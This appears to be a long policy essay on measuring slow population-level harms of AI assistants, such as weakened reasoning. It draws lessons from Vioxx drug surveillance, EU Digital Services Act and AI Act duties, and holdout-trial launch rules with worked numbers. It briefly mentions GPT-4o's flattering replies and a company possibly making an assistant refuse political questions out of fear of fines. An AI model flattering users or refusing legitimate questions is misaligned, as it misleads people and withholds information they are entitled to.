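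Companies often finish the required studies late. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined roughly 600 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had completed a little over half of them and had not started about a fifth. Some delays may be reasonable, but if a study of an AI assistant took six years, nobody would still be using the product by the time the study was finished.

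More data also doesn't settle how much proof a regulator should demand. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to calling a gun unloaded when 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets. The comparison is misleading, because a result that misses the usual 5% significance threshold doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of harm. But Graham was right that a study too small to find a harm offers little reassurance.

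In 2005, Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the FDA could not wait years for better data. They recommended prominent heart warnings on all prescription painkillers of this type, including older ones that had never had a long placebo-controlled trial. It makes sense to require less proof for adding a warning than for withdrawing a drug, since a mistaken warning harms patients less than a mistaken withdrawal. But a warning may also achieve less, if doctors ignore it as they seem to have ignored the 2002 label.

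### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug surveillance depends on information that is mostly missing for assistants.

| | Vioxx | An AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The same tablets for five years | Changes every few months |
| Users | Named on prescriptions | Hold accounts, often with several companies |
| Dose | Milligrams a day | Hours or messages, spent on very different tasks |
| Outcome | Hospitals record heart attacks | Nobody routinely records reasoning or knowledge |

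Frequent changes to an assistant are a serious problem for a long trial, but not an insurmountable one. The APPROVe trial enrolled its first patients in February 2000 and ended in September 2004. A developer would have replaced its assistant many times in that period. However, Jenkins and Seligman assumed that similar drugs shared the risk until good evidence showed otherwise, rather than waiting for a separate trial of every painkiller. Regulators could make the same assumption about assistants that share a feature, such as giving a verdict before any sources. The assumption is less secure for assistants, because a developer can change how one behaves with a few lines of instructions.

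Developers could already supply much of the information about users and doses. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes collecting information on who uses AI models, how they use them, and what harm results. It notes that this information is split between organisations, since one company may build a model, another run it on its servers and a third put it in an app.

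*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could ask for, including the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, and the purposes of users' requests. Governments would combine these with surveys and economic statistics. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer surveys.

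Regional adoption figures may be the most useful item on the list for detecting diffuse harm. If officials knew how quickly assistants had spread in each region, and someone tested people's knowledge there every year, researchers could compare early and late regions, as others compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. But regions that adopt AI first probably differ from later ones in schooling and income, and when an assistant reaches everyone at once, the differences in timing may be too small to help.

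Stein and colleagues also want governments to prioritize incident reporting, which European law already requires for serious incidents. These reports would help detect the equivalent of Bextra's skin reactions, such as an assistant encouraging someone to stop eating. They would not reveal a slight rise in false beliefs, for the same reasons doctors' reports did not reveal the danger of Vioxx.

Privacy limits how far governments should go in monitoring use. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would restrict political freedom. Usage totals by region or purpose are much less intrusive, and a knowledge test doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. Who pays for monitoring also matters. Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be of poor quality.

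Progress has been slow. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that companies collect some information on use and harm but generally don't share it, even as totals. It names Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude as an early exception. Anthropic has since let outside teams analyse conversations without seeing them. The report's list of social effects that developers and researchers could track covers jobs, the environment and AI-generated media, but not what people know or how well they reason.

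A national statistics office could measure that missing outcome. Each year it could give a random sample of adults a short test to take without AI, repeating some questions from year to year, and ask permission to link their scores to how much they used an assistant. Researchers could use any links between use and scores to decide where to run a trial, though the links would not prove that assistants caused a decline. The office should start before anyone suspects a particular product, as the student health survey used in the Facebook study did.

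## European law on harms to public debate

The European Union requires the largest online services to look for harm to public debate, though the law provides no way to measure it. This requirement is broader and vaguer than an order from American drug regulators to study a specific danger, such as heart attacks, after a medicine goes on sale.

### What the largest services must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers services such as social networks, online shops and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Their owners must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the service's design, operation and use. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral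 processes".

Because the law covers "foreseeable" harm, a company can't wait for proof that harm is occurring. The loss of shared facts fits the description of a foreseeable harm to public debate fairly well. Weaker individual reasoning fits less obviously, though a lawyer could argue that public debate suffers when fewer citizens can check a claim.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, has warned that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category". The Board was objecting to treating unpleasant or adversarial political speech as a systemic risk, so a decline in people's reasoning could still count as a harm to civic discourse. But the warning suggests that regulators will interpret the term cautiously.

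A company must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The pre-launch requirement is the closest the DSA comes to a launch test, but it is partly circular for slow harms, because the company needs some idea of a feature's effects to decide whether it has to assess them. Suppose OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to open every answer about the news with a verdict. If OpenAI thought the effect on users' habits was minor, or had never measured it, it could launch the change and cover it in the next yearly report. Even when a pre-launch assessment is compulsory, the company writes it and sends it to the Commission, and doesn't need approval to launch.

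If the company finds a risk, it must respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The law's examples include redesigning a feature, testing algorithms and getting better at detecting systemic risks. A year-long holdout group followed by a removal test would fit that description, but the law does not specifically require one.

Each year the company must also pay an independent firm to audit its compliance. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same subject in the previous year. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

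Researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's measures against them work. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. Google's logs should help answer that question because they record clicks.

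A company can ask the regulator to amend a request to give researchers data if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. This makes researchers' right to data less useful for studying diffuse harm, because the company may never have collected the relevant data. For example, OpenAI would have no scores to share if it had never tested how well its users reason without its assistant.

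### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT had about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its first risk assessment is due by then, so it was not yet due in early December 2026.

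Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal points out, but the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers queries, including by searching the web. The figure of 159 million counts users of the search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must also assess.

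If the duties apply only to ChatGPT's search function, they may miss some diffuse harm. Someone who regularly asks ChatGPT whether headlines are true is probably using search, so the duties should cover them. A student who has it write an essay may not be using search, yet some of the best evidence of lost learning comes from students, such as those in the Turkish mathematics experiment.

In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build. The Commission later designated it only as a search engine.

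These duties do not apply to assistants below the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28. A size threshold makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but it applies to each service separately. Five assistants with 40 million different users each would together reach more people than ChatGPT's search function does, and none of their developers would have to assess those harms.

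### What companies have written about civic discourse

Companies have published two rounds of these assessments, in late 2024 and late 2025. In a passage of its 2025 report quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, X named misleading information, voter intimidation and the presence of hateful groups as sources of risk to civic discourse. All three involve what other people do on the platform, and none would cover a gradual change in X's readers.

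*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the advocacy groups Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, grades reports by X and four other companies. It praises X's report for its clear structure and for recognising that people may become afraid to speak or may see only part of a debate. But X gave no figures that would let outsiders check whether its measures worked, and the groups rated that part of the report "weak".

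Google Search is a closer precedent for ChatGPT because both are designated as search engines. Its assessment focused on election disinformation and on showing people credible sources, but did not address how search more broadly shapes what people know.

Liberties and EPD gave 20 grades, four for each company, and none was higher than "limited", the middle of their five-point scale. The companies listed many measures but gave no baseline, no outcome indicator and no estimate of what would have happened without them. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether public debate had improved or worsened, let alone whether the service was responsible.

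The two groups campaign on these issues and chose their own benchmarks. They also worked from the published reports, and the Commission may have received more detail. But a missing baseline is a problem whatever the groups' politics, because without a baseline nobody can show that a measure is "effective", as the law requires.

Regulators have given companies little help. The Digital Services Act requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish best practices every year, but the Board's first two reports contained none, and the second states that companies should not treat it as guidance on compliance. The European Commission's first decision against a company for a poor risk assessment came in May 2026 and concerned illegal products on the shopping site Temu. There is no test for harm to civic discourse comparable to buying a toy and checking whether it is legal.

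OpenAI will probably find election errors the easiest part of its assessment. The Board's report includes a complaint from Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, that several chatbots gave false information about candidates and voting rules in reply to ordinary questions. OpenAI can count such errors before a launch, but the count measures only what the assistant says, not how it affects users.

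### A measured loss of 0.1 SD

If using an assistant for a year lowered people's unaided reasoning by 0.1 standard deviations, a randomized trial would need about 1,600 people with the assistant and 1,600 without it to detect the effect reliably. If all 159 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU lost that much, about 850,000 more of them would fall below the score that only 2% would otherwise fall below.

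| Legal duty | Would this result trigger it? |
|---|---|
| DSA risk assessment | Probably, for a designated service |
| DSA mitigation | Yes, if the company identifies a systemic risk |
| AI Act report of a serious incident | Almost certainly not |
| AI Act monitoring of high-risk systems | Not for a general assistant |
| Code of Practice risk management | Only if the loss counts as a systemic risk of the model |

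Under the DSA, OpenAI could no longer plausibly call the harm unforeseeable. Its duty to assess the harm would be stronger for civic discourse than for mental well-being, because the well-being provision covers only "serious negative consequences" for a person, and an effect of 0.1 SD isn't serious for any one user. The company would then have to choose a proportionate response. This might be a prompt to check sources, a redesign or a larger study, since the DSA doesn't require it to withdraw the product at any particular score.

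The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems directly. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A slight loss of reasoning ability fits none of these easily. A lawyer might try to stretch the provision on fundamental rights to cover it, but would have to identify a specific obligation that was breached when the assistant gave people correct answers. There may also have been no "incident or malfunction", because the assistant could have worked exactly as its developer intended. A wider definition would not help much in practice, since incident reports tend to miss small increases in common problems,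 as they did with Vioxx.

The AI Act also requires post-market monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to grade students or select job applicants. The provider must collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A general assistant isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. A tutoring app that grades pupils and uses the results to steer their learning could be high-risk, but its provider might satisfy the rule by monitoring the accuracy of the grades and never testing what pupils can do without the app.

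Under the original Act, most high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The final text of the 2026 amendments may differ, so a company planning around the proposed dates should check it.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

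Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind leading assistants, to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

Developers who sign the Code must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, for instance through deception or personalised targeting. An assistant that reliably checked facts for people, and so made them worse at doing it themselves, would not meet this definition.

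Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, which could cover the loss of 0.1 SD. But the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that the loss falls outside this definition because a much weaker chatbot would have caused it too. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because people can let any assistant think for them if it is good enough to trust.

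If a developer did recognize the loss as a systemic risk, the Code would be stricter than the DSA in requiring it to define in advance how much of the risk it would accept, which is close to setting a trigger. The developer would also have to keep monitoring the risk after release.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap. Under an explanatory passage in the AI Act, a model built into a designated search engine is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding risk duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The DSA assessment may therefore matter most for the slow effects of ChatGPT's search function.

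### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, would not cover the loss of 0.1 SD. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The state's law on companion chatbots, which took effect at the same time, deals mainly with suicide and the protection of minors. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes somewhat closer to covering such a loss. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Its list of harms includes the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, which could happen slowly, but it doesn't mention reasoning or shared knowledge.

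### A duty to look, or a duty to write reports?

The best argument for a broad duty is that without one a company has little reason to look for a harm that its customers can't see. A narrow law would also require lawmakers to know in advance what to measure. Lawmakers settled the text of the DSA about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law applies to ChatGPT only because they described risks in general terms. Vermeulen and Lemoine see the designation as a chance to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Companies must also keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, so if harm emerges later, investigators can find out whether the company had considered it.

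Liberties and EPD warn that risk assessment may become a "compliance ritual", and critics can cite the reports companies have produced as evidence. An auditor can easily confirm that a company held workshops and listed its measures, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the company looked hard enough for a slow decline in shared knowledge.

A vague duty could also do harm, because a company that fears a large fine may make its assistant refuse political questions, leaving voters with one fewer place to look up facts. The Board says that measures in this area must respect people's right to receive information on politically sensitive topics, but a company can't predict how regulators will balance that right against the risk.

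Liberties and EPD want the Commission to set core indicators, and they suggest publishing the variety of content people see and how strongly a service amplifies it. These figures would make the reports easier to compare, but they are proxies, and someone would still have to test them against what people know.

As a simpler step in the meantime, the Commission could ask each company to state how it looked for slow effects on its users and how small an effect its method could have detected. A company that had run a year-long trial with 1,600 people in each group could write that it would probably have noticed a loss of 0.1 standard deviations. If a company had only graded its assistant's answers, it would have to admit that it could not have detected a loss of any size.

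## Comparing the three methods and choosing a launch rule

European law largely leaves developers to decide how much evidence about slow effects they need before launch. The main methods of gathering that evidence differ in what they can detect and in whether they produce results early enough to be useful.

| | Staged rollout | Longitudinal user study | Post-market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
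| Harm it can detect | Quick changes in something the developer already scores | Gradual changes in the people studied, such as a lost skill | Rare, striking harms, or common ones that someone already records |
| Time to an answer | Days to weeks | A month for the British chatbot trial; until 2027/28 for Estonia's main results | Over five years for Vioxx, and then only from trials |
| Quality of comparison | Random, but it ends when everyone gets the new version | Strong if researchers assign the AI at random, weak if people choose their own use | Usually poor, because users differ from non-users |
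| Blind spots | Slow effects, and anything without a score, such as GPT-4o's flattery | Damage to common sources, people who drop out, and AI use in the comparison group | Small rises in common problems, and harms that people don't notice |
| Can the developer still undo the launch? | Yes; the GPT-4o rollback took about a day | It can withdraw the product, but habits may have formed; Estonia expanded before it had results | It can withdraw the product, but Merck could not undo the heart attacks |

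Short tests often predict the results of longer ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, where most experiments last two weeks or less. The experts thought effects rarely change direction later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

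That is reassuring about viewing and subscriptions, which a platform can measure from the first day. But developers don't normally measure users' reasoning, so they have no early figure to extrapolate. The exceptions are also worrying, because some involve content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than the others, but after two years they were less active.

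Some developers also test assistants on users simulated by AI models. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, note that developers can use simulations to study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them. But the simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods, and they can't reveal a risk that is absent from the models' training data.

Whatever evidence a developer collects, it also needs a rule for acting on it. Four such rules are worth comparing.

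### Launch unless someone shows harm

Companies launch assistants in roughly this way now, except that they first test for dangers such as weapons and hacking. The best argument for it is that nobody can discover a harm by waiting if the harm appears only in real use. Gans (2024) models this over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage d. The chance that regulators notice a real harm in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted the technology.

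If regulators can then withdraw it completely, a full release is worthwhile when

chance of harm < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Here δ is the weight given to the second period. Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the preceding step gives a plus sign. If b is 10, d is 60 and both periods count equally, a full release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is at most 29%. If nobody could learn from the first period, the limit would be b/d, or 17%.

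This rule is flawed because it assumes that wider use makes harm easier to notice. Wider use may expose a dramatic fault, but the heart attacks caused by Vioxx did not stand out even after millions more people took it. A full release also removes the comparison group. And the rule gives companies a reason not to look for slow harms, since they only have to act on the ones they find.

### Hold back until the developer shows safety

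Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, provided the classic argument for delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a piece of land that somebody could preserve or build on. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year, after learning more about what it is worth. An owner who builds can't go back. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth something:

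option value = E[value of the best choice after learning] − value of the best choice now

E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always make the same choice as before. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, society should adopt a risky technology gradually, and speed up as time passes without a disaster. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. Some uses may also be hard to reverse. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. If regulators can't set a different tax for each sector, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until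 the risk has fallen far enough.

But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology over time, however few use it, whereas Gans assumes that they learn from its use. Both can be right about assistants. A trial with volunteers before a general release could measure lost skills, but not damage to sources that everyone shares.

Delaying a launch has no value if it brings no new information. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about cases where nobody can resolve the ignorance. A developer that simply shelved its assistant for a year would know no more about its effects on users than it did before.

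Demanding proof of safety also has a more general problem. The strong form of the precautionary principle would restrict any activity that might be harmful until its supporters show that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a developer withholds an assistant, some patients will not question a bad prescription that it would have prompted them to question. People tend to overlook such missed benefits because they dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain.

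It is also impossible to prove that an assistant is completely safe. Detecting a loss of 0.02 SD would take 40,000 people per group, so even a trial with 6,400 per group could easily miss it. Sunstein accepts weaker forms of the precautionary principle, in which the response matches the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This seems a better guide for assistants than banning them until someone proves they are safe.

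### Launch with a holdout group and triggers fixed in advance

Under this rule, nearly everyone gets the benefits immediately, and the developer still collects the evidence it would need to change its mind. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even if a platform can run only a few.

Researchers can also use one holdout group to study more than one question. Twitter kept a random group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed while it ranked posts for other users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to estimate whose posts the ranking favoured. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study measured what people saw, but researchers could also have surveyed the same two groups about what they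 believed.

The main objection is that almost everyone is exposed while the study runs. If the harm is large and lasting, the answer comes too late for most of them. Another problem is that companies usually leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without having learned anything, according to *SQR* (2018), a paper on releasing features in steps. The paper recommends a holdout only where there is a clear question to answer. A trigger provides that question and makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result.

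### Let a tester's unease block a launch

OpenAI promised something close to this after the GPT-4o episode. Before the product reaches any users, a person can notice a fault that nobody thought to score. This method is also much cheaper than a year-long trial.

Nobody knows how often such warnings are right. Suppose five updates in every hundred are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. They would object to 22 of every hundred updates, and 19 of those 22 would be harmless. If a company cancelled all 22, it would soon stop listening to its testers.

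A more sensible rule would be for an objection to delay the launch briefly, say by two weeks, while staff try to design a test for the concern behind it. In April 2025, two weeks would have been long enough to check a sample of GPT-4o's replies for flattery. The delay would not help with slow harm, because a tester who spends an afternoon with an assistant can't sense how a year of correct verdicts from it would affect people.

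### Twenty quarters with an assistant

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between these rules depends on. Suppose an assistant released to everyone brings 10 units of benefit a quarter and, if it is harmful, also does 60 units of harm a quarter. A smaller release reduces both proportionally.

After four quarters, a study correctly shows whether the product is harmful. If it is harmless, everyone gets it for the remaining 16 quarters. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it, but half the harm persists among the people who were exposed.

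With a full release and no study, a harmless product is worth 20 × 10 = 200 units. A harmful one is worth 20 × (10 − 60) = −1,000. If the chance of harm is 20%, the average is

0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −40

With a 5% holdout, 95% of people have the product during the study:

- if harmless: 4 × 9.5 + 16 × 10 = 198
- if harmful: 4 × 0.95 × (10 − 60) − 16 × 0.95 × 30 = −190 − 456 = −646
- average: 0.8 × 198 − 0.2 × 646 ≈ 29

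With a release to 10% of people until the study ends:

- if harmless: 4 × 1 + 16 × 10 = 164
- if harmful: 4 × 0.1 × (10 − 60) − 16 × 0.1 × 30 = −20 − 48 = −68
- average: 0.8 × 164 − 0.2 × 68 ≈ 118

Repeating the last step with a 2% chance of harm gives a different winner:

| | If harmless | If harmful | Average, 20% chance of harm | Average, 2% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, no study | 200 | −1,000 | −40 | 176 |
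| Full release, 5% holdout | 198 | −646 | 29 | 181 |
| 10% release | 164 | −68 | 118 | 159 |

At 20%, a wide release does too much lasting damage before the study results are in. At 2%, the benefits lost through a narrow release outweigh the harm it prevents. The holdout does slightly better than a full release without a study because it gives up only two units and occasionally prevents a disaster.

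We can find the point at which the choice changes. Giving the product to everyone during the study, instead of to no one, adds four quarters of benefit, or 40 units. If the product is harmful, it also adds four quarters of full harm and 16 of half harm, equivalent to 12 quarters of full harm. So the net gain is

40 − 12 × (chance of harm) × 60

The expected benefit and harm of exposing more people balance when the chance of harm is about 5.6%. Above that, the developer should expose as few people as the study allows, which need not be 10% of users. A study of lost skills might need only several thousand volunteers. Below 5.6%, the developer should release the assistant to everyone except the holdout group.

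We can calculate the option value of waiting from the same numbers. At a 20% chance of harm, releasing the product for the last 16 quarters without new information would be worth −32 on average, so it would be better not to release it, which is worth 0. A developer that knew whether the product was harmful would release it only if it was harmless, which is worth 128 on average, so the option value is 128. At a 2% chance of harm, the option value is only 16, while waiting four quarters would forgo about 35, so waiting isn't worth it.

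### A study that misses half of real harms

So far we have assumed that the study is always right. Suppose instead that it misses half of all harmful products, and that the developer releases the missed ones to everyone. Each missed product then loses 50 units a quarter for 16 quarters, or 800 units, on top of the losses during the study.

With the holdout, a harmful product comes to −190 − 800 = −990 if the study misses it and −646 if the study catches it, for an average of −818. With the 10% release, the average of −820 and −68 is −444.

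| | Average, 20% chance of harm | Average, 2% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, no study | −40 | 176 |
| Full release, 5% holdout | −5 | 178 |
| 10% release | 42 | 152 |

The order stays the same, but at 20% the narrow release loses almost two-thirds of its value, and the release with a holdout becomes slightly worse than never launching.

Whether to launch after a study finds no harm depends on how likely the study was to detect it. In this study, finding no harm lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. Launching is then worth 10 − 0.11 × 60, or about 3 units a quarter, so it is still reasonable. If the study could not have detected the harm at all, the chance would still be 20%, and launching would lose an expected 2 units a quarter.

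### Shared sources and rival products

Because of spillover, neither a 10% release nor a holdout group can reveal damage to sources that everybody uses. If this is the only kind of harm and the developer expands after finding nothing, the averages at 20% are −33 for the narrow release and −40 for the release with a holdout, both about as bad as having no study.

If wider use reveals more, as Gans assumes, the ranking would even reverse. If the study detected 10% of harmful products after a 10% release and 95% after a 95% release, the narrow release would be worth about −18 and the wide one about 26. But a wide release would reveal a collective harm only if someone had measured shared knowledge beforehand and had another place to compare it with.

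Releasing the assistant to everyone in a random tenth of the regions would at least allow a comparison with the other regions, but it would still miss damage to national newspapers or to reference sites that all regions share.

Competition also weakens a narrow release. Suppose half the people who can't get the new assistant use an equally risky rival during the study. Then 55% of people are exposed instead of 10%, and the average at a 20% chance of harm falls from 118 to 71. This assumes the rival company also withdraws its product when the results come in. If it doesn't, many users will move to it, and the first developer's restraint will achieve little.

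Sunstein warns that safety margins can drive people to more dangerous products. A careful developer might therefore do harm by holding back its assistant if its competitors are less careful. Regulators have good reason to prevent this by applying the same launch rule to every large assistant. The risk is still a weak reason for a developer to run no study, since the holdout in the example requires so few resources.

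### When the harm estimate is a guess

The 20% chance and the 60 units of harm are both guesses. Only their product affects how widely to release during the study, so a 20% chance of 60 units leads to the same choice as a 40% chance of 30. That leaves one number to guess instead of two, but guessing it still requires someone to decide how much time saved, or how many good answers, would make up for a small loss of reasoning across a population.

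The share of harm that persists is just as important, and researchers can at least measure it. If all of the harm persisted after withdrawal, the narrow release would be better whenever the chance of harm exceeded 3.3%. If none persisted, that threshold would be about 17%, and at a 20% chance of harm the release with a holdout would be worth 120 instead of 29, almost as much as the 127 from a narrow release.

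There is little evidence on how long these effects last, though the Norwegian colonoscopy study suggests that a lost skill may return. A pupil who never learned to check a source has no skill to recover, so a developer could reasonably release the assistant widely to adults, with a holdout group, and narrowly to schools, even if it thought harm was equally likely in both.

The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica with a similar result. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it, but this mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefited the rest of the world. For assistants, too, better measurements of the harm would probably improve decisions more than a better formula for option value.

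### Models that change before the study ends

OpenAI replaced the GPT-5 model of August 2025 after seven weeks. A year-long study of such a model would report on a product that nobody could use any more. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem even for ordinary websites, where companies often keep improving a feature during a long experiment. The result then measures the combined effect of all the versions, and it is hard to tell which one caused it.

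For some decisions, the sequence of models is the right thing to study. A regulator that wants to know whether a year of using assistants weakens reasoning doesn't need to separate the effects of the spring model from those of the autumn one, since real users get both. The result is less useful to a developer that has to decide what to change.

One solution is to run a holdout experiment on a single behaviour, such as giving the verdict first, because the experiment can continue through every update. Its result would still be relevant after a year if the behaviour has much the same effect with a newer model. The developer could check this with short experiments on the new model, for instance by comparing how often people open the sources.

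Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the old model for paid volunteers, as the British researchers did with a downloaded model. Model updates would then not affect the results, but the results would describe a product that gets more out of date each month. The company would also be knowingly running a model with old faults, so it would need a way to fix security problems without changing anything else.

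The developer could instead give each update to a random half of users three months later than the rest. That would isolate the effect of each update, but smaller effects take more people to detect. If a loss of 0.05 SD built up evenly over four updates, each would contribute only 0.0125 SD, and detecting that would take 16 times as many people, or about 102,000 in each group.

### What a developer should have to disclose

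Li and colleagues want developers to consider evidence about sustained use when deciding whether to deploy. A developer would state which outputs and patterns of interaction it had tested, on which people, with which settings, and how long it had followed those people. The settings matter because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may affect people differently from the same model without memory. Reversible safeguards could go into use while better evidence was still coming in.

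For the assistant that checks headlines every evening, such a statement might read: "We tested 2,000 verdicts for accuracy and followed 3,000 adults for eight weeks with memory switched on. We have no evidence about people under 18 or about effects after eight weeks." A school could learn from this that the developer had no evidence about pupils under 18.

To limit cost and delay, Li and colleagues would scale the evidence to the product's role. But they set no numerical threshold for "proportionate" evidence, and a developer could honestly disclose that it had studied almost nothing and then launch anyway. Disclosure lets outsiders see what the company doesn't know, but changing what the company does also requires someone to decide in advance which result would stop the launch.

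### A specimen trigger

Suppose the developer of the headline assistant wants to open every answer about the news with a verdict, and keeps a holdout group on the old behaviour of showing the sources first. Its trigger might look like this:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Outcome | How accurately users judge 20 new headlines without an assistant, compared with the holdout group |
| Threshold | An estimated loss of 0.035 SD or more, with at least 6,400 people tested in each group |
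| Deadline | Testing starts 12 months after launch, and the results are due 30 days later |
| Person who must act | The head of safety, who restores the old behaviour for everyone within 14 days |

The threshold is lower than 0.05 SD, the loss the developer is worried about, because every estimate contains some error. If the threshold were 0.05 SD and the true loss were exactly that, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. With 6,400 people in each group, a threshold of 0.035 SD would catch a true loss of 0.05 SD about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2.5% of the time if there were no effect.

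An average can also hide a group that does badly, as Li and colleagues point out, but checking dozens of groups afterwards will produce false alarms. The developer could name one group in advance, such as users under 25, and test another 6,400 people from it on each side. The extra test would roughly double the risk of a false alarm.

A missing result has to count as a failure, because a developer could otherwise put off its study, as many drug companies have done, or report that too few people had taken the test. Under this trigger, the head of safety would restore the old behaviour if the deadline passed without a valid result, which would give the company a commercial reason to finish the study.

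Someone outside the company should choose the headlines and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise the developer could improve the score without improving anyone's judgement, for example by showing users similar headlines in the weeks before. One expert Sigerson and colleagues consulted described how this happens with ordinary metrics. A platform notices that people active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, so it sends everybody a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 stops predicting activity on day 60.

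The head of safety should not also be responsible for the product's growth. The board might keep the power to overrule the decision, since a trigger set a year earlier can turn out to be badly designed. If the board uses that power, it should have to publish its reasons along with the result. An outside safety committee, like the one that oversaw the APPROVe trial of Vioxx, could receive the results at the same time as the company.
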